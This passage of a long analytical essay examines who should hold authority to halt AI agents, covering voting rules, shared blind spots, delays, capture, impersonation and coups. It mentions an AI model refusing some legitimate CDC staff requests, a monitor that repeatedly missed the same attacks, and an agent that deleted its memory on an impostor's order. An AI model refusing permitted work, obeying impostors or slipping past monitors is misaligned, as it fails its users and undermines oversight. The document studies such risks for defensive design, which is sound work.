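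Another of Ye's examples combines the rules. The plant shuts down when two of its three pressure sensors agree, and closing either of two valves is enough to stop the flow. An AI operator could likewise require two of three people or monitors to agree that something is wrong, then both cancel the agent's key and stop its server in case one of these steps fails. But a single computer connects the sensors to the valves in Ye's plant. If it fails, neither valve gets the signal, so adding more sensors or valves would not remove this single point of failure.

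### Blind spots that everyone shares

All these calculations assume that people and sensors make mistakes independently, but they often don't. The caterer's three holders may all read the same log. If the log records an order for 400 cases as 400 jars, none of them will see anything odd.

Suppose that in 10% of faults, a shared blind spot hides the problem from all three. In the other 90%, each notices 80% of the time, as before. With the any-one rule, the agent now stops in 0.9 × 99.2% = 89.3% of the cases where it should. With ten people who share the blind spot, the figure is still just under 90%, while the chance that somebody stops a sound agent rises to 40%.

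Adding someone with different information helps far more. Suppose the caterer adds only the vendor's clerk, who sees the delivery but not the log and would notice half of all faults. The agent then stops 94.6% of the time, because the clerk catches half of the faults that the others cannot see.

The 10% is invented, but shared failures have been measured in equipment. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the staff. They separated independent failures from those in which several components failed from the same cause, such as corrosion or a bad maintenance procedure. They suggested that engineers assume a shared cause for 11% to 20% of dangerous hidden failures, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had assumed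 5% to 7%. The share varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment. SINTEF, the Norwegian institute that ran the study, has since updated the values.

Voting loses most of its benefit if even a small share of false alarms have a common cause. If that share is 10% in Ye's formula, the three sensors with two-out-of-three voting cause a needless shutdown about once in 96 years, not once in 2,000. The plant still has far fewer needless shutdowns than under the any-one rule, but nearly all the remaining ones come from the common cause, and making the individual sensors agree more often would not prevent them.

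Engineers typically assume that if one copy of a piece of software fails, all the others doing the same job fail with it, according to a report from the Finnish research centre VTT. Giving three copies of one AI monitor the authority to halt a system is therefore closer to having one holder than three. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials. If it had been equally likely to catch each attack and the trials had been independent, it should have missed no more than about three attacks every time. Running the same monitor repeatedly would not have caught those 20, but a person or a different model might have.

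Three people who rely on that monitor would have the same blind spot. People can also develop a shared blind spot by talking to each other, as probably happened to the Sydney nurses who told each other what they expected to find.

### One update, 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a false halt by sending a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the update crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but that hospitals and airlines were among the organisations affected.

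CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a missing value. The company regularly sends its software files listing patterns of behaviour that suggest an attack. One kind of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to match against them. The tests and the first few updates let the 21st field match anything, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The July update required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

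The update had passed an automated checker, but the checker also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. An error can get through several layers of checking if they share the same wrong assumption. The tests also missed the error, because whoever chose the test data had put the same match-anything setting in the 21st field every time, so more tests of that kind would have passed as well.

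The fault then reached everyone because CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages. It now sends them to a small group of computers first and checks for problems before sending them to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting and crashing again. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

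A company that supplied the same stop control to thousands of AI operators could cause a similar outage. One bad update might halt every agent, or leave every agent without a working stop. The company should release changes to the control in stages, and each operator should keep another way to stop its agent that doesn't depend on those updates, such as cancelling the key by hand. An emergency order to stop a dangerous model should not be staged, because the model would keep running wherever the order hadn't yet been sent.

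### Leaving it to the others

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned against assuming that more guards would make nuclear sites safer. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his comparison with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy the others. Sagan says Boeing calculated this kind of trade-off when it chose two engines for the 777. Similarly, an extra person who can halt an agent may catch a fault that everyone else missed, but may also make a mistake or be tricked by an attacker.

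Unlike engines, people also know about each other, and they may take less care because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls "social shirking". Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because its switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that nobody caught the mistake partly because so many people were checking, but a smaller group might have missed it too.

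Backups can also encourage people to take more risk. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers worried that cold weather would affect a rubber seal in its booster rocket. Managers at the company that built the booster dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal as a backup, but the cold made both seals stiff. An operator might make a similar mistake by raising an agent's spending limit because three people can stop it, even though all three read the same log.

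How much shirking matters is uncertain. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows that Sagan's results depend on an assumed figure. In Sagan's model, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, a larger force quickly becomes almost perfect. Bunn found no public data showing which assumption is more accurate.

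The same assumptions can be applied to the caterer's three holders, who each catch 80% of faults when working alone:

| Effect of each extra person on the others | Each person catches | Any one of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| 5% less effective | 72.2% | 97.9% | 81.1% |
| 15% less effective | 57.8% | 92.5% | 61.6% |
| 15 percentage points less effective | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |

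Shirking does much more damage when two people must agree. In the last two rows, the two-of-three rule loses its clear advantage over a lone holder, because a lone holder who catches 80% would stop more faulty agents.

Having colleagues present can also make people more willing to act. Bunn notes that guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and that more colleagues might persuade them to stay. Similarly, an engineer who is afraid to stop a profitable agent alone might do it if a colleague agreed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three arguments, but a simulation can't show how strongly real people react to each other.

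### Waiting for the second vote

An agent keeps working while people decide whether to stop it, and a halt that comes too late is effectively a missed one. Perez points out that when harm is fast and physical, a stop command that arrives seconds late may come after the damage.

Suppose the caterer pages all three holders at once, and each takes ten minutes to answer on average, with response times following an exponential distribution (many short waits and a few long ones). On average, the first answer arrives after 3.3 minutes, the second after 8.3 and the third after 18.3. If the agent were losing about $10 million a minute, as Knight Capital's trading system did, waiting for the second answer would cost an extra $50 million.

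Some of the holders will also fail to recognise the fault when they do answer. If each still has an 80% chance of recognising it, the chance of stopping the agent in time is as follows:

| Time until the damage is done | Any one of three | Two of three | All three | A lone holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 98.6% | 85.5% | 43.9% | 76% |
| 5 minutes | 67.8% | 23.5% | 3.1% | 31.5% |

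When there is half an hour to halt the system, waiting for a second person does little harm. When there are only five minutes, requiring two of three holders to agree works worse than having a single holder. Even letting any one of the three halt the system fails a third of the time, so the operator needs an automatic circuit breaker for harm that fast.

Asking people one after another is slower still. Sah and Stiglitz reckon that delays are longest in a hierarchy, where each level waits for the one below, and shortest in a committee whose members all review a project at the same time. BNB Chain contacted its validators one by one and took about four hours to halt. Sui's validators froze the stolen money about two hours after the Cetus exchange had acted alone. Validators don't supervise AI agents, but these were at least real groups trying to stop ongoing financial losses.

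Where stopping for a few minutes is safe, an operator can avoid most of the delay by letting one person impose a temporary hold and taking the vote afterwards. The agent stays off unless two of the three people agree that it is sound. It stops as quickly as under the any-one rule, but two people would soon release it after about 1,340 of the 1,412 false halts in the first table. Two people who don't recognise a real fault can still overrule the one who does. This would happen in nearly 10% of faults if they voted without discussion, so the person who imposed the hold should show the others the suspicious orders before they vote.

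### Replacing the invented numbers

The caterer could measure most of these figures with test orders. Once a week, someone could add either a wrong order or a strange but genuine one, such as the wedding order, to a copy of the log. Before talking to each other, the three holders would each say whether they would halt the agent. After a year, the caterer would know roughly how often each person catches a fault and how often each would halt the agent when nothing was wrong.

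The same answers would reveal shared blind spots. In the example with a 10% blind spot, each holder misses 28% of all faults. All three would miss the same fault about 2% of the time if their misses were independent, but almost 11% of the time with the blind spot. In 50 planted faults, the caterer would expect about five that nobody noticed, compared with about one if the misses were independent. Chance could blur the difference in so small a test, so similar companies would learn more by combining their results. The people who plant the faults should also come from outside the holders, because holders would plant only faults they can imagine.

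Bunn similarly recommends testing guards with mock attacks designed by independent teams, though he concedes that guards behave differently when they know they are being tested. An operator could measure shirking by telling staff on some nights that they are alone on watch and on others that two colleagues are also watching, then comparing how many planted faults they catch. Somebody else should watch the real agent, without the staff knowing, on the nights when they believe they are alone.

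Response times are easier to measure. The operator can page the holders of halt authority without warning, including at three in the morning, and record when the first, second and third answer. It should compare these times with how fast the agent can do damage, estimated from the agent's spending limit and its actions per minute.

Only data from ordinary operation can show what share of alerts come from real faults. Perez's figures can't show this because he counted incidents in which something had already gone wrong. The operator would have to record every alert, including false alarms, and check a sample of the quiet periods for faults that raised no alert. It could estimate the cost of needless stoppages from its own bills. Serious missed halts should be so rare that it would need other companies' figures to estimate their cost, and the harm to outsiders may not appear in any company's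 accounts.

No drill could confirm a false-halt rate as low as the 0.01% in the first table. If all three people must agree to a halt, the caterer would have to review about 8,000 sound cases to expect one false halt. The 0.01% comes from multiplying the three people's 5% rates together, which is valid only if they never make the same mistake for the same reason.

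## Capture, coercion and impersonation

Someone who wants to misuse the caterer's off switch can choose which of the three holders to bribe, threaten or deceive, whereas honest mistakes affect them more or less at random. A rival caterer might want the ordering agent halted on the morning of a wedding, while a vendor who profits from surplus jars might want it to keep running.

### How many people an attacker needs

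If any k of n holders can halt an agent, an attacker who controls k of them can force a halt. To block a halt, the attacker must control n − k + 1 holders, which leaves fewer than k free to act. The last two columns below assume that two of the three holders share a boss, so an attacker who wins over the boss controls both.

| Who must agree to a halt | To force a halt | To block a halt | To force one, with a shared boss | To block one, with a shared boss |
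|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the holders are independent, the number an attacker needs to force a halt and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, which is four here. Raising the threshold therefore makes a halt harder to force but easier to block. A majority is a sensible compromise when both attacks are equally worrying. If each attack should require at least m holders, the group must have at least 2m − 1 members. For example, a group needs five members if each attack should require three.

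Holidays and flat phone batteries also make a halt easier to block. If one of the caterer's three holders is on a plane, both of the others must agree under a two-of-three rule, so bribing either one is enough to prevent the halt.

A temporary hold that any one person can impose and two can lift limits what an attacker gains by capturing one holder. A captured holder can stop the agent only until two honest colleagues lift the hold. An attacker who wants the agent to keep running has to control two people to lift a hold imposed by an honest holder. A captured holder could still impose a new hold every ten minutes, so after two of a holder's holds have been lifted in a day, the caterer should require a second person to support that holder's third.

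### Independent holders

A boss with two subordinates in a two-of-three group can both force and block a halt, so the group is no stronger than a single holder. The caterer's problem is worse because its owner employs the other two holders, the head of purchasing and the engineer, and so effectively controls all three votes whatever the threshold. This is tolerable while the agent's mistakes cost only the owner money, but less tolerable if the agent starts sending vendors false threats of legal action and the owner likes the resulting discounts.

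An operator should count how many separate parties an attacker would have to win over. No single manager can sack all the holders of the halt authority if they have different employers, and no single government can arrest them all if they live in different countries, as the keepers of the internet's root key do. The holders should not all own shares in the company or all use the same login service or software to give their approval.

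Outsiders are more independent, but they take longer to reach and know less about the system. As a compromise, the caterer might choose the owner, an outside accountant and somebody at the purchasing platform. The accountant would be slow to answer at three in the morning, which is another reason to let one person impose a hold first.

### Revenue, rivals and the person who says stop

An officer who halts a supplier's popular model can expect to hear from colleagues, investors and the chief executive about lost sales and customers who moved to rivals.

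In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, an arrangement meant to let directors put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

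A board that could not keep a chief executive out for a week would probably struggle to keep the company's main product switched off for a month. However, nobody in this case was trying to halt an AI system, and the employees may sincerely have thought the board was wrong.

European privacy law offers a model for protecting an individual decision-maker. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, penalise or dismiss them for doing it, or give them other duties that conflict with it. An officer in charge of halts could have the same protections, plus a fixed term and pay that doesn't depend on sales. Removing the officer early should require a board vote and a written explanation to the regulator.

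An employer could still abolish the post or leave it without staff. California's 2025 law on advanced AI bars large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but the right to report a danger is much weaker than the right to stop the system causing it.

### Governments that shut down the internet

Governments already have an off switch for the internet, and many of them use it. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. The count includes slowed connections and blocked apps as well as complete blackouts. Myanmar and India account for slightly more than half of the total.

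Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns. Another 64 coincided with protests or political instability, 12 with elections and 11 with school exams, and a few had more than one trigger. Outside India, where the law requires the government to publish its orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties.

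The exam shutdowns are less violent but perhaps more relevant to AI. Iraq's government shut down the internet nationwide 36 times between May and September to stop students from cheating. A power described as exceptional can become a routine way to deal with a minor problem, even when using it does great harm to people who have nothing to do with that problem.

Access Now campaigns against every internet shutdown, so it has no reason to look for justified ones, and its count may miss some. The count also doesn't show how often governments with strong courts would misuse a power to halt AI. But the roles are much the same as under the AI Kill Switch Act. Officials typically order the shutdown and private companies carry it out, as six carriers did in Tripoli during protests in May 2025. A company with staff and equipment in the country will find it hard to refuse.

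International condemnation has done little to prevent internet shutdowns. The UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of online information in 2016 (Internet Society, 2026), yet Rosson and Anthonio found that 75 of the shutdowns in 2025 continued into 2026.

AI suppliers could give a government a more precise tool for censorship than an internet shutdown, because they can suspend a single account. People notice when their city's internet is down, but few will know that a newspaper's translation agent stopped working the week before an election.

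### The Pentagon's fear of an off switch

A government may fear that a supplier controls the off switch. In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

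The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the restrictions on Claude. He threatened that if it refused, he would either exclude it by declaring it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them.

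Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The law he used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

The department's main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot do this, which the department did not rebut. Anthropic hands over a finished copy of the model and then cannot see the military's prompts, change the copy or shut it down. Its two restrictions exist only in the contract. The department then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update.

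On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She noted that the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, two judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

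A model that stops by itself poses a different danger from a supplier with a remote switch, because a model trained by its supplier to refuse certain work can refuse even on a server the supplier cannot reach. In a milder case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

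Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the department, objecting that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The general concern is reasonable, since Microsoft cut off a refinery's email. But a military can guard against this by running its own copy, testing each new version before installing it and keeping a second supplier ready. The department was already doing the first two, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another supplier.

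Running a private copy has a cost, though. If a military agent starts doing harm, nobody outside the military can stop it.

### Safeguards that came too late

Under the law Hegseth used, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Lin concluded that the written finding was boilerplate and that the letters to Congress discussed no alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, not the intelligence under secretary, and Michael was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic saw the documents behind the decision only after it sued.

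Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a temporary order on 26 March, which limited the immediate damage. The company had feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the department did not have to keep using Claude, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

After the August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was presumably relying on the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear that case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so, in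 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Anthropic is right, other suppliers may hesitate to insist on any restriction, including a right to halt. In June, Anthropic faced the opposite pressure when the Commerce Department ordered it to withhold two models because their safeguards could be bypassed.

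### Agencies and the firms they regulate

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each firm has a lot to gain from a favourable rule and will pay for lobbyists and experts, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. The AI industry fits this theory well, because a few rich suppliers hold most of the evidence about their models and employ many of the people who understand it.

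If Stigler is right, an agency with power to halt AI will tend to set its threshold too high and act too late. It might be stricter with outsiders, since a large supplier could gain from an order against a smaller rival or a free downloadable model.

Aviation and oil drilling provide some evidence that companies can capture their regulators. A US House committee reported in 2020 that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration had sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. The agency that supervised offshore drilling safety also collected royalties from the oil companies, until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

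Research on officials who later work for industry is more mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission to defend its targets had generally been tougher enforcers. Being tough may help a lawyer win a good job. An engineer at an AI agency could have the same incentive to be tough, but might also earn a good reputation among suppliers by not shutting down their systems.

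Most of the evidence on regulatory capture in AI is expert opinion. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy for a 2024 paper, and 15 of them described companies influencing policy by setting its agenda. These interviews don't establish that any agency has changed a decision to suit a supplier.

An agency could protect itself from capture by employing its own engineers, reading suppliers' logs directly and leaving the promotion of the AI industry to another department. It should also have to explain any refusal to act, and people harmed by a system should have the same right to a reasoned decision that Perez would give operators. Otherwise a captured agency could do nothing, and no one would have an order to challenge.

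### A halt as a check on seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a much larger abuse, the seizure of a country. This has usually required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could seize power without them.

The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or company could deploy systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system. A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers.

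South Korea's brief period of martial law in 2024 showed that human reluctance can help check an abuse of power. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got in and voted within about three hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. Armed AI agents loyal to the president might have carried out the same orders without hesitation.

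Giving outside bodies the power to halt such systems could restore some of this protection. If a court, the legislature and an independent inspector could each stop the military's agents, a president would have to control all three to prevent a halt. These bodies would also need the means to enforce a halt, since a court order achieves nothing if the president's supporters guard the servers. Permits that expire unless several bodies renew them would help with that.

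A stop power can also help someone carry out a coup. A president who could halt everyone else's AI systems while keeping their own running would have a great advantage over the legislature, the press and the rest of the army. If any one holder can order a halt, an enemy could disable a country's defences by capturing a single holder. Halting a military system should therefore probably require more holders to agree than halting an ordering agent does, and those holders should come from different branches of government.

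All this is speculative, because nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. Halts would also be a poor defence against a system with a secret loyalty, because nobody would know to stop it until it acted on that loyalty. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want audits for hidden loyalties, rules against helping with coups, and oversight by more than one party.

### Orders from impostors

An attacker can impersonate someone who has the authority to halt a system instead of bribing them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in AI agents that had email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to match an agent's owner. The agent detected the different account in a channel where it had dealt with the real owner, but in a new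 private channel it accepted the name and, when told to, deleted files that held its memory and settings.

The experiment was exploratory and does not show how often agents make this mistake. Still, it seems fairly clear that software outside the model should check who is giving an order, because the model may judge a stranger by the name on the screen.

A strict identity check slows an emergency stop and shuts out people without a signing key, such as a child in a smoky kitchen. The operator can set the strictness of the check according to the consequences of each action. Anyone nearby could pause the agent briefly without proving who they are, but restarting it, deleting its memory or keeping it off for a week would require a signed order.

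Signed orders failed in a different way at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. On 21 February 2025 thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, took about $1.5 billion from a wallet that required several people to sign. They had compromised a developer's computer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. The signers' screens showed what looked like a routine transfer, but their signatures authorised a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Their separate signing devices did not show the transaction in a form they could easily check.

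Every signature was genuine, and the thieves didn't have to bribe or threaten anyone. The signers relied on the same software, so the thieves only had to corrupt one source of information. An operator that wants two people to approve a restart should let them read the order on devices from different makers, in plain words such as "allow the ordering agent to spend $3,000". For an important order, one holder could also phone another and read it aloud.

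Attackers may also target the halting equipment itself. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware, later named Triton, on controllers used only to shut the plant down in an emergency. Someone had left a physical key on the controllers in a position that allowed reprogramming over the network. The intruders might have been able to stop the controllers from responding to a dangerous fault, or to make them shut down a healthy plant.

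The attackers made mistakes, and the controllers twice detected a problem and shut down part of the plant. Investigators found the malware after the second shutdown. In 2022 the US government announced charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute. The plant lost production, but a controller that failed to report its own fault could have led to deaths. An AI operator could similarly design its gate to close when the gate detects a change to its own software, provided that the agent can stop safely. The operator should also require someone to be physically present to change the gate's settings.

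### What each safeguard can do

Authentication guards against impostors but not against a real holder who is corrupt or under threat. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch off the alarm while silently calling for help. An operator could adapt this idea by letting a threatened holder sign a restart with a second key, which would start the agent without permission to spend money and alert the other holders. This might delay an attacker, although one who knows about the second key will be watching for it.

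A public log would record who ordered each halt, when and why, in a form that nobody can quietly edit. Browsers use a similar method to expose forged website certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has generally rejected new certificates that don't appear in public logs. A log of halts would make it visible if a government repeatedly used them to silence its critics, though it would not prevent this. If a halt involved an unfixed security flaw, the details might have to stay secret for a few weeks, but the log could still show that an order existed.

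Written reasons are useful if somebody independent checks them. Hegseth's boilerplate finding technically met the requirement but evaded its purpose. An order should identify the evidence for the halt and the narrower halts that the official rejected, and someone with no part in the dispute should write the risk assessment.

An expiry date prevents an emergency order from lasting by default. In 2025, Togo's government slowed the internet every day from 9 a.m. to midnight for more than two months. A short limit would at least have forced the government to justify each extension. But a government can issue the same order again, as Iraq's did for its exams. Each renewal should require new evidence and preferably a different official's approval. The agent should not restart automatically when a government order ends.

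Courts are the most independent check on this list but often the slowest. A West African regional court ruled in 2025 that Senegal's internet shutdown was unlawful, about two years after it happened. In the Pentagon case, a judge acted within weeks, but two courts then reached different conclusions about closely related orders. A company that has to obey an order until a court rules needs a right to a ruling by a set deadline.

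These safeguards work much better against false halts than missed ones, because when someone improperly leaves a system running, there is usually no order to authenticate, publish or appeal. Operators should therefore also log every decision to keep a system running after a serious alert, including who made it and why. Such a log would have included OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its test continue.

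### The designs compared

| Who can halt | How an attacker could force a halt | How an attacker could block one | Single point of failure | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer at the operator | Bribe, threaten or impersonate the officer | Do the same, or have the officer sacked | The officer | Protection from dismissal, and a deputy |
| The supplier | Lean on its executives, or frame a customer | Switch to another supplier or a downloaded model | The supplier's monitoring | An independent appeal with a deadline |
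| Two of three holders | Control two holders, or the software they share | Control two holders, or one if another is away | Shared software or a shared boss | Different employers and devices |
| A government agency | Put political pressure on its head | Lobby for a high threshold, or hide evidence | The official who signs | Expiry, and reasons for refusing as well as acting |
| A circuit breaker | Push the measured value over the limit | Raise the limit, or falsify the reading | The sensor or the limit | Separate approval for every change |
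| Users and bystanders | Press the button | Hide the harm, or punish people who press | The button, if there is only one | Short holds that the operator can release |
| Several parties with different powers | Control one party for a brief hold, more for a long one | Control whoever can lift a hold | The channel that connects them | Holds that last until an accountable person lifts them |

An operator can block the supplier's halt without corrupting anybody, which is not true of the other arrangements. The circuit breaker trips automatically, so an attacker has nobody to threaten at that moment, but they can approach the person who sets the limit months earlier, when nobody expects trouble. Under the last arrangement, an attacker has to win over more people to impose a long halt than under any of the others, but if the same login service verifies every party's orders, breaking into that service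 may be enough.
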